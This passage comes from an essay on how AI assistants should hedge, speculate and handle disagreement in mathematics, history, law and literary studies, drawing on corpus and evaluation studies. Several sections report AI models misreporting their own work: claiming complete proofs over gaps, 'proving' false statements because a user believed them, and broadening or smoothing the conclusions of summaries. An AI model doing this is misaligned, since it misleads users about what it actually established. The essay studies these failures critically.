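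We can tell why she used the word by asking what would make her delete it. A conclusive DNA test would make her delete it from the claim about the bones, but no further evidence would make her delete it from the review, because she is already sure.

Hyland writes in *Disciplines and Discourses* that a hedge indicates how much confidence a claim deserves and leaves readers room to disagree. The researchers he interviewed acknowledged that their wording doesn't always match their confidence. A sociologist admitted to "building a façade of authority" and wanting to stand behind a claim "even when I'm uncertain". A biologist described the opposite pressure: people in the field don't encourage each other to "nail their colours to the mast", because a bold paper might not get published.

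### Counting hedges and boosters

Hyland searched 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines, and examined each hit to make sure that the word was working as a hedge or a booster. These are his rates per 1,000 words:

| Discipline | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 |
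| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 |

The philosophers hedged almost twice as often as the physicists, but they also used more boosters than anyone else, so a high hedge count doesn't mean that a field's writers are timid. Hyland attributes the pattern to how much writers share with their readers. People in the humanities and social sciences share fewer methods and assumptions with theirs, so they have to argue more openly, conceding some points and insisting on others. Scientists also leave themselves out of their hedges. A sociologist might write "I think this would be a mistake", while a biologist writes that a result "could be interpreted as" showing something.

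Hyland didn't count any of our four fields. Two of them, mathematics and history, appear in a study of about 1.6 million words of journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra (2025), *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?* Their figures per 100,000 words show how misleading a hedge count can be:

| Expressions | Mathematics | History |
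|---|---|---|
| Hedges, on a broad list | 921 | 708 |
| Adverbs of likelihood, such as "perhaps" and "probably" | 28 | 77 |
| Verbs of certainty with a that-clause, such as "show that" and "prove that" | 315 | 80 |

Historians used hedging adverbs more than writers in any of the other seven disciplines. One historian, for example, wrote that in the late 18th century inoculation "probably accounted for much of the mortality advantage associated with wealth". Mathematicians used more words from the broad list than historians did, but that list includes "assume" and "suppose". A mathematician who writes "suppose that n is even" is setting up a case, not expressing doubt, so the adverbs are a better guide to doubt. A developer who saw only the first row of the table might wrongly tell an assistant to hedge more in mathematics than in history.

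Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra mainly wanted to know whether such features could identify a discipline without reference to what the words mean. They started with nine groups of features and kept the five that best separated the "hard" sciences from the "soft" ones. Those five separated mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering from history, linguistics, political science and business studies. Hedges and boosters weren't among them. The five were stance adverbs, which do include "perhaps" and "probably", attitude markers such as "surprisingly", and clauses that depend on an adjective, noun or verb, such as "the belief that". A field's voice involves much more than how often its writers hedge, so an assistant could sound much like a historian without hedging at the same rate.

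### A habit that changes

Hedging customs also change over time. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, compared 240 articles in education, history, mechanical engineering and physics from 1960, 1990 and 2020. They checked each word in context, so "could" counted when it meant "might possibly" but not "was able to". Hedges and boosters together fell by 32.5% between 1960 and 2020.

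Most of the fall was in hedges, which dropped by 36.5% in history, 38.3% in mechanical engineering, 38.8% in education and 40.2% in physics. Boosters declined significantly only in history and education. Most of the decline in hedges came before 1990 in physics and mechanical engineering, but afterwards in history and education. By 2020, "probably" was no longer among the 15 most common softening words of its type in history or education.

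The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample has only 20 articles per field and year. Yang and Guo cite an earlier study by Hyland and Jiang that found a different trend in the sciences, with hedges becoming more common in biology and electrical engineering between 1965 and 2015. Both studies found a decline in the fields closer to the humanities.

The decline is a problem for anyone who wants an assistant to copy a field's wording. On these figures, a historian in 1960 used over 50% more hedges per page than one in 2020. Historians of Richard III had largely the same chronicles in both years, so the evidence can't explain much of that change. Yang and Guo suggest that publishers prefer more definite claims, and that writers in the humanities and social sciences have been adopting the style of the hard sciences. An assistant that copied today's historians would reproduce the effects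 of those pressures along with the field's honest doubts. If it learned from articles of every decade, it would mix their levels of hedging and match no historian's practice.

Language models have begun to affect hedging as well. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, without a matching rise in assertive language. The paper takes this as a sign that AI writing tools strip out caution, though comparing abstracts from before and after can't prove that. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging declined in preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology after ChatGPT's release but increased in medical ones. Even so, an assistant that copies a field's current style may partly be copying other models.

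AI reviewers could further reduce hedging. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested how three models scored differently worded versions of the same papers. Adding hedges to a confident version lowered the scores from all three. Adding boosters to a cautious version also lowered all three scores, so the models weren't simply favoring confident wording. Authors who revise to raise their scores from such reviewers will delete hedges, even if their results are no stronger.

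### Where models lose doubt

AI models often read research findings in their most confident wording. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, to rate on a scale of 1 to 10 how strongly authors claimed their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion, where authors tend to explain what could be wrong, but in the humanities and social science journals they were about equally strong throughout. Abstracts are usually free to read, while many full articles are behind a paywall, so a model may learn the stronger version of a finding without its caveats.

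Thelwall also compared fields, and the model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, for example in a journal on fractals and related mathematics. All the journals came from one publisher, and only 193 humanities articles had all three sections. Thelwall chose a model as the judge because its users will receive its impression of a paper. But he points out that models might use a paper's topic as a cue to its certainty. If so, an assistant could treat a claim as doubtful merely because it is about a novel.

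Models can also drop qualifications when summarising a text they have in full. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific and medical texts. They looked for three changes: from a result about particular people to a general statement, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The three Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in how broad their conclusions were.

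The summaries often left out something other than a hedge. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which adds a hedge but broadens the claim from the people in one trial to coffee in general. In another example, weekly doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, and the paper specified the doses and the other treatments they were on. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", without the 26-week limit, and adding "may be" would not restore it.

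Instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. On medical abstracts, the share of DeepSeek's summaries that broadened the original rose from 29% to 67%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. Expert summaries of the same medical articles stayed close to the originals, and the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion that the experts' did.

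All these models are from early 2025 or before, so the rates are probably out of date. The measure is also strict, since a change of tense counts as broadening even when the evidence would justify a general statement. But the distinction between hedges and scope doesn't depend on these models, and it also applies to history. Mancini reported that some people already suspected that the elder boy was dead. If an assistant writes that "contemporaries may have believed Richard killed the princes", it has kept a hedge but changed "some people" to "contemporaries", a death to a killing by Richard, and one boy to both.

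*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) analysed clinicians' edits to notes drafted by AI. Among 62,811 passages that they rewrote, the number with at least one hedge rose from 5,088 to 6,756. Some of the added doubt may reflect things the clinicians knew and the software didn't, but on balance they found the drafts too definite. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of clinical notes, penalises a model both for turning a possible diagnosis into a definite one and for adding doubt that the original note didn't contain.

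### Where models add doubt

In essays, models have the opposite fault. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He distinguished genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to evidence or a degree of likelihood, from what he calls performed hesitancy, such as calling a question complex without saying what is uncertain about it.

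The models used genuine hedging markers in about 24 of every 100 sentences, slightly fewer than the experts' 28. But they performed hesitancy about twice as often as either human group. They also left the matter open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for the experts. Bakhshi's explanation is that models have learned to write "remains an open question" whether or not the evidence is inconclusive.

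A model did the annotation, and nobody systematically checked it against human judgement. The prompt also included an instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this made the models' hedging more genuine, but it could also have encouraged some of the open endings. The essays covered philosophy, psychology, technology policy and other subjects, and he doesn't give separate results for each.

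A hedge is most useful if it means the same thing every time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They took a hedged sentence from a model's answer, such as one with "I think", and had the model answer the same question several more times. They treated the model as more confident when fewer of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They averaged this confidence for each hedge and each set of questions.

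The averages held up fairly well within one set. GPT-5's average for a phrase was off by about 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set, but by 26 points on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model across sets, with its error growing from 8 points to 12. This result bears on Toulmin's point that "probably" should have the same force in every field, although the sets weren't organised by academic discipline. If an assistant's "probably" varies this much between tasks, a user can't safely assume that it means the same in a legal answer as in a historical one.

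The models also barely distinguished one hedge from another. They ranked the phrases in much the same order on every set, but for most models this was largely because they were more confident when they didn't hedge at all. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Readers can learn something from whether such a model hedged, but little from whether it chose "possibly" or "likely".

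### Hedge as the field hedges, or only to report doubt?

A developer could tell an assistant to hedge as people in the relevant field do. The best argument for this is that words get part of their meaning from custom. If philosophers hedge nearly everything, an unhedged sentence may strike a philosopher as unusually certain. An assistant that ignored the custom could then mislead her with wording intended to be exact.

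The other option is to hedge only to express doubt. To see why this helps a reader decide what to check, suppose that 20 of 100 claims are shaky, and that the reader checks every hedged claim and trusts the rest.

| Policy | Hedged claims | Shaky claims among them | Shaky claims the reader misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge only the shaky claims | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Also hedge half the solid ones, out of courtesy | 60 | 20 | 0 |
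| Hedge only half the shaky ones, to sound authoritative | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Hedging out of courtesy triples the number of claims a reader has to check, and she may soon stop checking if she finds that two out of three hedges are only polite. Leaving out hedges to sound authoritative is worse, because it makes half the doubtful claims look well supported. Hyland's interviews suggest that real fields mix both habits. A specialist may know her own field well enough to allow for them, but she can't do the same when she asks the assistant about an unfamiliar subject.

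When an assistant answers questions, then, the better rule is to hedge only to report doubt. It can still be courteous without pretending to be unsure, by crediting what is right and keeping a friendly tone. Suppose the student's proof of her lemma divides by x in the third line, and x can be zero. "There may be a small issue in line 3" is polite, but she could reasonably decide to ignore it. "Line 3 fails when x is zero, and the rest of the proof works" is just as kind and tells her what to fix.

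The rule fits less well when the assistant writes on someone's behalf. A historian who wants help with a book review may want to say "may have overlooked" as a courtesy, and her readers will understand it that way. The assistant can follow her field's custom, as long as the wording doesn't claim more than the evidence supports.

A more serious difficulty is that a model has to know how doubtful a claim is before it can report the doubt. Liu and Cohan's results give little reason to trust fine distinctions such as "possibly" against "probably", so it is safer for an assistant to give the reason for a hedge. An employee who reads "I haven't checked whether a later court overruled this" knows exactly what to look up, however the model uses "probably". Reasons also expose performed hesitancy, because a model that can't say what is uncertain has no grounds for the hedge. The assistant also has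 to keep the details of who, when and how many, because a hedge can't replace a lost qualification.

Hedges would still be more common in some fields than in others under this rule. An answer about the princes contains more doubtful claims than one about a textbook lemma, so it needs more hedges. But an answer about the date of Richard's coronation needs none, even though it is history, and an answer about whether an unproved conjecture is true needs at least one.

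### Two answers, rewritten

Suppose a student asks whether Mrs Grose sees Miss Jessel's ghost at the lake in "The Turn of the Screw". An over-hedged answer might read:

> It could be argued that Mrs Grose may not see the ghost in this scene, although this is a complex question and different readers might perhaps reach different conclusions.

Anyone with the book can settle this, so the four hedges report doubt that doesn't exist. A model could write such an answer if it had learned that literary questions are always open. A better answer is:

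> No, she doesn't. When the governess points across the lake, Mrs Grose asks, "Where on earth do you see anything?" It's less clear whether the ghost is real. Edmund Wilson thought the governess was hallucinating, but the scene would also fit a ghost that only some people can see.

The doubt now applies to the interpretation and not to the plot. The student can quote the first half in an essay as fact, and she knows she will have to argue for anything she says about the second.

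The employee asks whether she can ignore her noncompete clause, which covers Houston for a year. An under-hedged answer might read:

> No. Texas courts enforce reasonable noncompete clauses, and one year within a single city is reasonable, so yours is enforceable.

The general rule is right, and the limits probably are reasonable. But the answer assumes a fact that the assistant doesn't have. The employer promised her confidential information in return for her agreement, and she hasn't said whether she ever received it. A better answer is:

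> I wouldn't ignore it, because it is probably enforceable. Texas courts enforce limits that are reasonable in time, area and type of work, and a one-year limit within Houston is likely to qualify. But if your employer never gave you the confidential information it promised, you may have a good argument that the clause doesn't bind you. I haven't checked for recent rulings, so I suggest asking a lawyer about both points before you resign.

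This version has more hedges than the original, and each marks a doubt she can do something about. The assistant uses "probably" for a claim that depends on a fact she can look up in her own records, and "likely" for one that depends on how a court would see the limits. The last sentence is hedged because it depends on a search the assistant hasn't made. The general rule has no hedge because it is in the Texas statute.

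## Speculation: when a guess may be offered and how it is marked

Scholars often speculate, which means they offer a claim as possible without the support their field requires for asserting it. A mathematician tells colleagues which theorem she expects to hold, and a lawyer tells a client how a judge will probably rule. All four fields allow this if the guess has reasons behind it and readers can tell it is a guess.

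### Conjectures and sketches in mathematics

As a teenager in the 1790s, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of prime numbers and noticed that the primes thin out in a regular way. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n (the natural logarithm of n) is prime. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Nobody proved this until 1896, but it was a good conjecture because it was exact and anyone could test it against longer tables. Pierre de Fermat had less evidence when he guessed that every number in the sequence 3, 5, 17, 257, 65,537 and so on is prime. Each number in the sequence is found by subtracting 1 from the previous number, squaring the result and adding 1. In 1732, Leonhard Euler found that the next number, 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417, so it is not prime.

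A proof sketch is another kind of guess, because it sets out the route of a proof and assumes that the steps left for later will work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) suitably labels an internal model's answers to the first ten First Proof problems "proof attempts". The label proved necessary because, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, one attempt that the company had been confident about was wrong, though after hearing from experts it judged at least five likely to be correct.

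### False proofs, in 2025 and now

The typical failure in mathematics is to present a gap as a proved step. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof competition for high school students. Experienced olympiad competitors marked the answers. The best model earned 12.6 of 42 points, and seven of the 11 earned 2 or fewer. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. In two attempts, however, OpenAI's o3 conceded that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. Another model, o3-mini, often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial".

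A model can also "prove" a false statement because the user believes it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 competition problems so that each required a proof of a plausible but false statement. In one case, the original task was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon, and the altered task was to prove that this difference was 40. GPT-5 accepted the false statements 28.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1% of the time. On problems that originally called for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 21% when it could solve the original and 47% when it couldn't.

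The models' answers depended heavily on how the user worded the request. Qwen3-4B, a small model, went along with more than half of the false statements when told to prove them. When asked to prove the opposite of each of the same statements, it set out to do so 97.7% of the time. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first cut the rate at which it went along with false statements by about 34 percentage points, but none of the remedies the team tried eliminated the problem.

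The best models now do much better. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad. They also run a monthly test, BrokenArXiv, which asks models to try to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. A model gets 3 points for identifying the claim as false, 2 for admitting that it has no complete proof or has changed the statement, 1 for changing it silently, and 0 for claiming a proof. These are some scores from September 2026, as a share of the maximum:

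| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% |
| A model that always admitted failure | 67% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% |

GPT-6.1 Sol claimed to prove the false statement in only 2 of 106 answers. It called the statement false in 55 and reported having no complete proof in 49. A model could get a similar result by refusing to prove anything, so Dekoninck and colleagues also tested it on true statements from the same papers. It claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 answers, reported a gap in 34 and wrongly rejected the statement in 2. The four answers that were wrong about whether a statement was true all concerned the same question, and all relied on a well-known "theorem" from 1996 to which one of the new papers had found a counterexample. Many mathematicians would have relied on the published result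 too.

An earlier edition of the test shows how a model can present a gap in a proof as a valid step. One false statement covered spaces of every dimension from two upwards, but it holds in two dimensions and fails in three. No model detected the error. Most proved the two-dimensional case and treated it as enough, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the result "trivially embeds" into the other dimensions. An and colleagues found, similarly, that models skip the hardest part of a proof and keep working on the easy steps. Their system makes the model tag the key original step so that a checker knows where to look.

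Scoring rules can also discourage bluffing. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe how models in the first round of First Proof wrote long, polished proofs that were wrong when they could have said that they didn't know. In the October 2026 round, a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and the best system solved nine. But every submission from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors, so the penalty didn't stop that system from submitting bad proofs.

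Other work can build on an error before anyone notices it. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics papers a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). If an author names the steps she is least sure of, others can check those steps before building on them.

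### One lemma, written three ways

Suppose the student's lemma is that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30 for every whole number n. The main idea is to factor the expression:

n⁵ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) × (n² + 1)

An assistant that can finish the argument should write a proof:

> The first three factors are consecutive, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. We still need a multiple of 5. If n leaves remainder 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5, then n, n − 1 or n + 1 is a multiple of 5. If the remainder is 2, then n = 5k + 2 and n² + 1 = 5(5k² + 4k + 1). If it is 3, then n = 5k + 3 and n² + 1 = 5(5k² + 6k + 2). So the product is a multiple of 2, 3 and 5, and therefore of 30.

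If it has the idea but can't finish, it should write a sketch and name the gap:

> The first three factors are consecutive, so their product is a multiple of 6. I still need a factor of 5. If n − 1, n or n + 1 is a multiple of 5, we're done. Otherwise n² + 1 would have to be a multiple of 5, and I haven't proved that it is.

If it has only seen the pattern, it should offer a conjecture and give its reasons:

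> I expect this is true, but I don't have a proof. A computer check found no exceptions up to n = 1,000. The expression also contains three consecutive factors, so it is always a multiple of 6.

A bluffing assistant would write the proof but replace the remainders with "clearly, one of the factors is a multiple of 5". That sentence is true, so someone looking only for false statements would miss that it skips the one step that takes some thought. The sketch is more useful to the student because she can see exactly what to work on and can finish the proof by trying the two remainders that are left.

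Suppose she then notices that n³ − n is always a multiple of 3, n⁵ − n of 5 and n⁷ − n of 7, and asks for a proof that nᵏ − n is a multiple of k for every odd k. Instead of flattering her with a false proof, an honest assistant would point out that 2⁹ − 2 is 510, which isn't a multiple of 9. It could add that her pattern does hold whenever k is prime, a theorem Fermat stated in 1640.

### Reconstruction in history

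Historians often have to guess at what the records don't cover. In 1556 a man arrived in the French village of Artigat and claimed to be Martin Guerre, a peasant who had disappeared eight years earlier. Martin's wife, Bertrande, lived with him for about three years before a court exposed him as an impostor. The historian Natalie Zemon Davis argued in a 1983 book that Bertrande knew he was an impostor and went along with it. No document records Bertrande's private thoughts, so Davis reasoned from a judge's account of the trial and from what she knew about the lives of peasant women in the region. She told readers that the book was partly her own invention, "held tightly in check by the voices of the past". In 1988 another historian, Robert Finlay, objected that the sources show Bertrande was deceived. Readers could follow the dispute because Davis had told them she was reconstructing.

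Counterfactuals are guesses about what would have happened if something had gone differently. In 1997 the historian Niall Ferguson proposed limiting them to alternatives that people at the time demonstrably considered. The coronation of the elder prince, Edward V, passes this test, because the royal council had set a date for it in June 1483. If it had gone ahead, Richard might well have lost his position as protector of the kingdom, since the last protectorate for a boy king had ended with the boy's coronation in 1429. That guess is respectable, but a guess about what religion England would have today is much weaker, because it depends on thousands of later events.

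An AI assistant can easily write a story that hides the gaps. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, Finn and Khosrowi discuss chatbots, including ones at the European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg, that answer questions from an archive's digitised documents. They think these tools are very useful for finding documents, but they worry that archives also invite people to ask historical questions, such as what happened on 1 January 1944, and present the replies as if they came straight from the past. For example, the European Parliament's website announced that its archives "now speak directly to citizens".

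The argument starts from the choices made between an event and the chatbot's answer. Somebody wrote a document for a purpose, an institution kept it, and someone later chose to digitise it. Software may have introduced errors into the text. The chatbot then picks a few documents that seem relevant. The European Parliament's assistant, for example, used at most 10 documents per answer, drawn from 75,000 checked files, or about 5% of the 1.5 million in the archive. A historian would ask what is missing at each stage, compare the sources and put them in context. The chatbot skips these steps and writes a fluent account from a few documents, so a reader may not notice that it involves interpretation.

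Finn and Khosrowi anticipate the objection that people misunderstood archives long before chatbots. They reply that chatbots make the problem worse because they are more error-prone and harder to question than human experts. Their evidence about users is thin. It includes an online comment that welcomed the European Parliament's tool as history that is "not filtered, not opinionated", but they didn't test how readers understand the answers. They acknowledge that the chatbots sometimes warn about bias in the documents or say that an answer draws only on those documents. Newer assistants may make fewer errors, but a more accurate chatbot would have the same gaps in its sources, so the argument doesn't depend much on the error rate.

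They propose that archives clearly distinguish finding documents from answering historical questions, and say at the outset how many documents the assistant can search and of what kind. Archives should also drop slogans such as "Ask the Archives" and could call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an "answer". Historians should disclose how they used the assistant, and archives can help by letting them download the conversation.

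These proposals would help, but a label on the whole output doesn't show which sentences are guesses. Suppose an assistant writes:

> As rebellion spread in the autumn of 1483, Richard realised that the princes were too dangerous to keep alive and ordered their deaths.

The rebellion is well documented, but Richard's thoughts and his order are not. A better answer would be:

> We don't know what happened to the boys after the summer of 1483. Richard controlled the Tower and had a motive, so many historians think he probably had them killed. No surviving order or reliable confession confirms it.

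Smoothing can also remove evidence that a source does contain. The press release *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports that the Cornell historian Jan Burzlaff asked ChatGPT to summarise survivors' testimonies recorded in 1995. ChatGPT left out Luisa D.'s memory of her mother cutting her own finger to give her dying child drops of blood. Burzlaff concludes that such systems are good at coherence but poor at contradiction. Any summary omits details, and the release doesn't compare ChatGPT's summaries with human ones, so this case is better evidence of the risk than of its frequency. An assistant that summarises testimony should at least keep the contradictions and silences, since a historian may need them to judge what happened.

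### Predictions in law

American law sometimes requires judges to guess. When a federal court has to apply Texas law to a question that the Texas Supreme Court hasn't decided, it predicts how that court would rule. Lawyers call this an "Erie guess", after a 1938 case. The federal appeals court that covers Texas can instead send the question to the Texas Supreme Court. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes went further in 1897 and said that by "the law" he meant only "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

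A good legal prediction starts from the statute and the existing rulings, and explains why the new case is like some of those rulings and unlike others. Tax lawyers in the United States have unusually precise labels for how likely a tax position is to succeed. "Will" means success is close to certain, and "should" is somewhat weaker. "More likely than not" means a chance above 50%, while "substantial authority" can mean a lower chance.

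The typical failure is to state a prediction as settled law, which is wrong even if the prediction comes true. In 2005, the Texas Supreme Court hadn't yet decided *Sheshunoff*, where it later made noncompete clauses like the employee's easier to enforce. A lower court had followed the 1994 decision in *Light* and ruled against the employer. A lawyer who told a client that the Supreme Court might well change course would have made a good forecast. But telling the client that the clause was already enforceable under the new rule would have misstated the law, and the client might have gone to court without knowing that he had to get the law changed to win.

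An assistant should therefore state the legal rule separately from its forecast, as the rewritten answer to the employee did. If no Texas court has ruled on facts like hers, the assistant should say so, because that is the main reason the forecast is a guess.

### Conjecture in literary studies

Editors of old texts have to guess the original wording where a printer or copyist has made a mistake. In the 1623 text of Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a character describing the dying Falstaff says that his nose was as sharp as a pen, "and a Table of greene fields". This makes little sense, so the 18th-century editor Lewis Theobald proposed "a' babbled of green fields", where "a'" means "he". His guess suits a dying man whose mind is wandering, and it explains the mistake, because "babld" could look like "table" in the handwriting of the time. Many editors print his version with a note that gives the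 1623 wording. Editors of Greek and Latin texts often put angle brackets around words they have added, and daggers around a passage they think is corrupt but can't repair, so that readers can tell which words are guesses and which problems remain unsolved.

Critics also make conjectures about what an author intended. Henry James's sister Alice suffered from a nervous illness for much of her life and died in 1892, a few years before "The Turn of the Screw" appeared. In 1963 the critic Oscar Cargill suggested that her illness had helped inspire the governess. The suggestion is reasonable because the dates fit and James knew about the illness at first hand. But a critic who wrote that "James wrote the story out of guilt about his sister" would need evidence such as a letter or a notebook entry, because that would be claiming to know his feelings.

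An invented motive of this kind is the typical failure in literary studies. It is tempting because it sounds like a line from a biography, and no reader can refute it from the novella. An assistant can avoid it by giving the known facts first and then presenting the connection as a conjecture, naming the critic who proposed it if there is one.

### The cost of forbidding guesses

People need guesses to decide what to investigate, and a developer who prevented all these failures by telling an assistant never to speculate would take those guesses away. Gauss's conjecture gave mathematicians something to prove for a century. An editor of *Henry V* who refused to guess would have to leave "a Table of greene fields" in the account of Falstaff's death. A user who asks "what do you think happened to the princes?" already knows that nobody is certain, so telling her only that doesn't help much.

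Labelling a claim as a guess matters because it lowers c, the harm of a wrong answer in the earlier scoring rule, and so lowers the threshold for stating the claim. Suppose a false claim about a proof strategy, stated as fact, would waste weeks of a student's time, so that c is 9 and the threshold is 90%. If the assistant offers the same idea as a guess, she might test it for an hour before relying on it. With c at 0.1, the threshold falls to about 9%, so a labelled guess can be worth offering even when it is probably wrong.

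This calculation assumes that the reader sees the label and can test the idea. A long list of weak guesses would use up the time the label was meant to save, so the assistant should offer only the few best ones and say how to test each. It should also be more careful when the user can't test a guess before acting on it. The employee who plans to resign on Friday can't find out by then how a judge would rule. The assistant should tell her what its prediction depends on and what she could lose if it is wrong.

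## Disagreement: when to give one answer and when to give several

Historians disagree about whether Richard III had the princes in the Tower killed. He either did or he didn't, so some of them must be wrong. Critics also disagree about whether the ghosts in "The Turn of the Screw" are real, but two opposing readings may both be sound. An assistant that handles both disputes in the same way will mislead users about one of them.

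### Three cases

A question may have one answer that people know, or one answer that nobody has yet been able to establish, or more than one sound answer. Every field has questions of all three kinds:

| Field | One answer, known | One answer, not known | More than one sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether the primes ever run out (they don't) | Whether the abc conjecture is true, until someone publishes a proof that others can check | Arguably, whether the continuum hypothesis is true |
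| History | Whether Richard III was crowned in July 1483 (he was) | What happened to the princes | Whether the Middle Ages ended in England in 1485 |
| Law | Whether California voids most noncompete clauses (it does) | Whether the employer ever gave the employee the promised information, if the records are lost | Whether a fish was a "tangible object" under a certain federal statute, before 2015 |
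| Literary studies | Whether Mrs Grose says she sees the ghost at the lake (she doesn't) | Whether Shakespeare wrote "babbled of green fields" | Whether the ghosts are real |

The continuum hypothesis holds that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. By 1963, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown between them that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. Some set theorists hope that better axioms will settle it. Others, such as Joel David Hamkins, think that there are many legitimate universes of sets and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others.

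When a question has an answer that nobody knows, the probabilities of the possible answers must add up to 100%, so an assistant that puts Richard's guilt at 75% has 25% left for everything else. It would make little sense to give a 40% chance that the ghosts are real and a 60% chance that they are imaginary, because there may be no fact about which they are. The assistant should instead explain what supports each reading and what is hard to explain under it.

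Scholars sometimes disagree about whether a question has one right answer or several. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that legal rules don't settle hard cases, so a judge has to choose and thereby makes new law. Ronald Dworkin replied that even a hard case nearly always has one right answer, though good lawyers may disagree about what it is.

### Hirsch and Fish

The American critic E. D. Hirsch wanted literary questions to have one answer. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) he argued that the words of a text can usually bear several meanings, so critics need a standard for choosing between them, and that the only workable standard is what the author meant. He separated this fixed meaning from a work's significance, which can differ for every reader because it is how the work relates to something else, such as a modern reader's ideas about childhood.

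One of Hirsch's examples is a short poem by Wordsworth about a dead woman, "rolled round in earth's diurnal course" with rocks, stones and trees. Cleanth Brooks found horror in it because she is now as lifeless as the stones, while F. W. Bateson found consolation because she has become part of nature. Hirsch thought the words allowed both readings, but judged Bateson's more probable because Wordsworth at that time seems to have regarded even rocks as in some sense alive. Hirsch treated the dispute as a historian would, using incomplete evidence to judge what Wordsworth had in mind.

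Stanley Fish, another American critic, thought that readers contribute much more to a text's meaning. In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), he recalls leaving a reading list of linguists' surnames on a blackboard and telling his next class, who were studying religious poetry, that it was a poem. The students readily interpreted "Jacobs" as a reference to Jacob's ladder and "Thorne" as a reference to the crown of thorns. Fish concluded that readers find what their training has taught them to look for. He called a group with the same training an interpretive community, and argued that these communities, not the text alone, determine which readings are acceptable.

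Fish held that a community rejects many readings outright at any given time. But the blackboard story proves less than he wanted. He believed his students could have done the same with any list of names, yet "Thorne" gave them more help than "Smith" would have, which suggests that the words also contribute to the reading.

An assistant can draw on either Hirsch or Fish, depending on the question. A student who asks what James meant is asking Hirsch's question, for which the notebooks and letters are relevant evidence, while a student who asks how critics read the story is asking something closer to Fish's. If the question could be either, the assistant can say which one it is answering.

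### What "The Turn of the Screw" leaves open

The last sentence of the novella describes the boy Miles, whose "little heart, dispossessed, had stopped". It is clear from the text that he dies, but not why. If the ghosts are real, "dispossessed" can mean that Peter Quint has lost his hold on the boy, who doesn't survive the struggle. Edmund Wilson, who thought the governess imagined the ghosts, concluded that she frightened Miles to death.

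Other claims about the story range from certain to hopeless:

| Claim | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Miles's school has refused to take him back | Fixed by the text |
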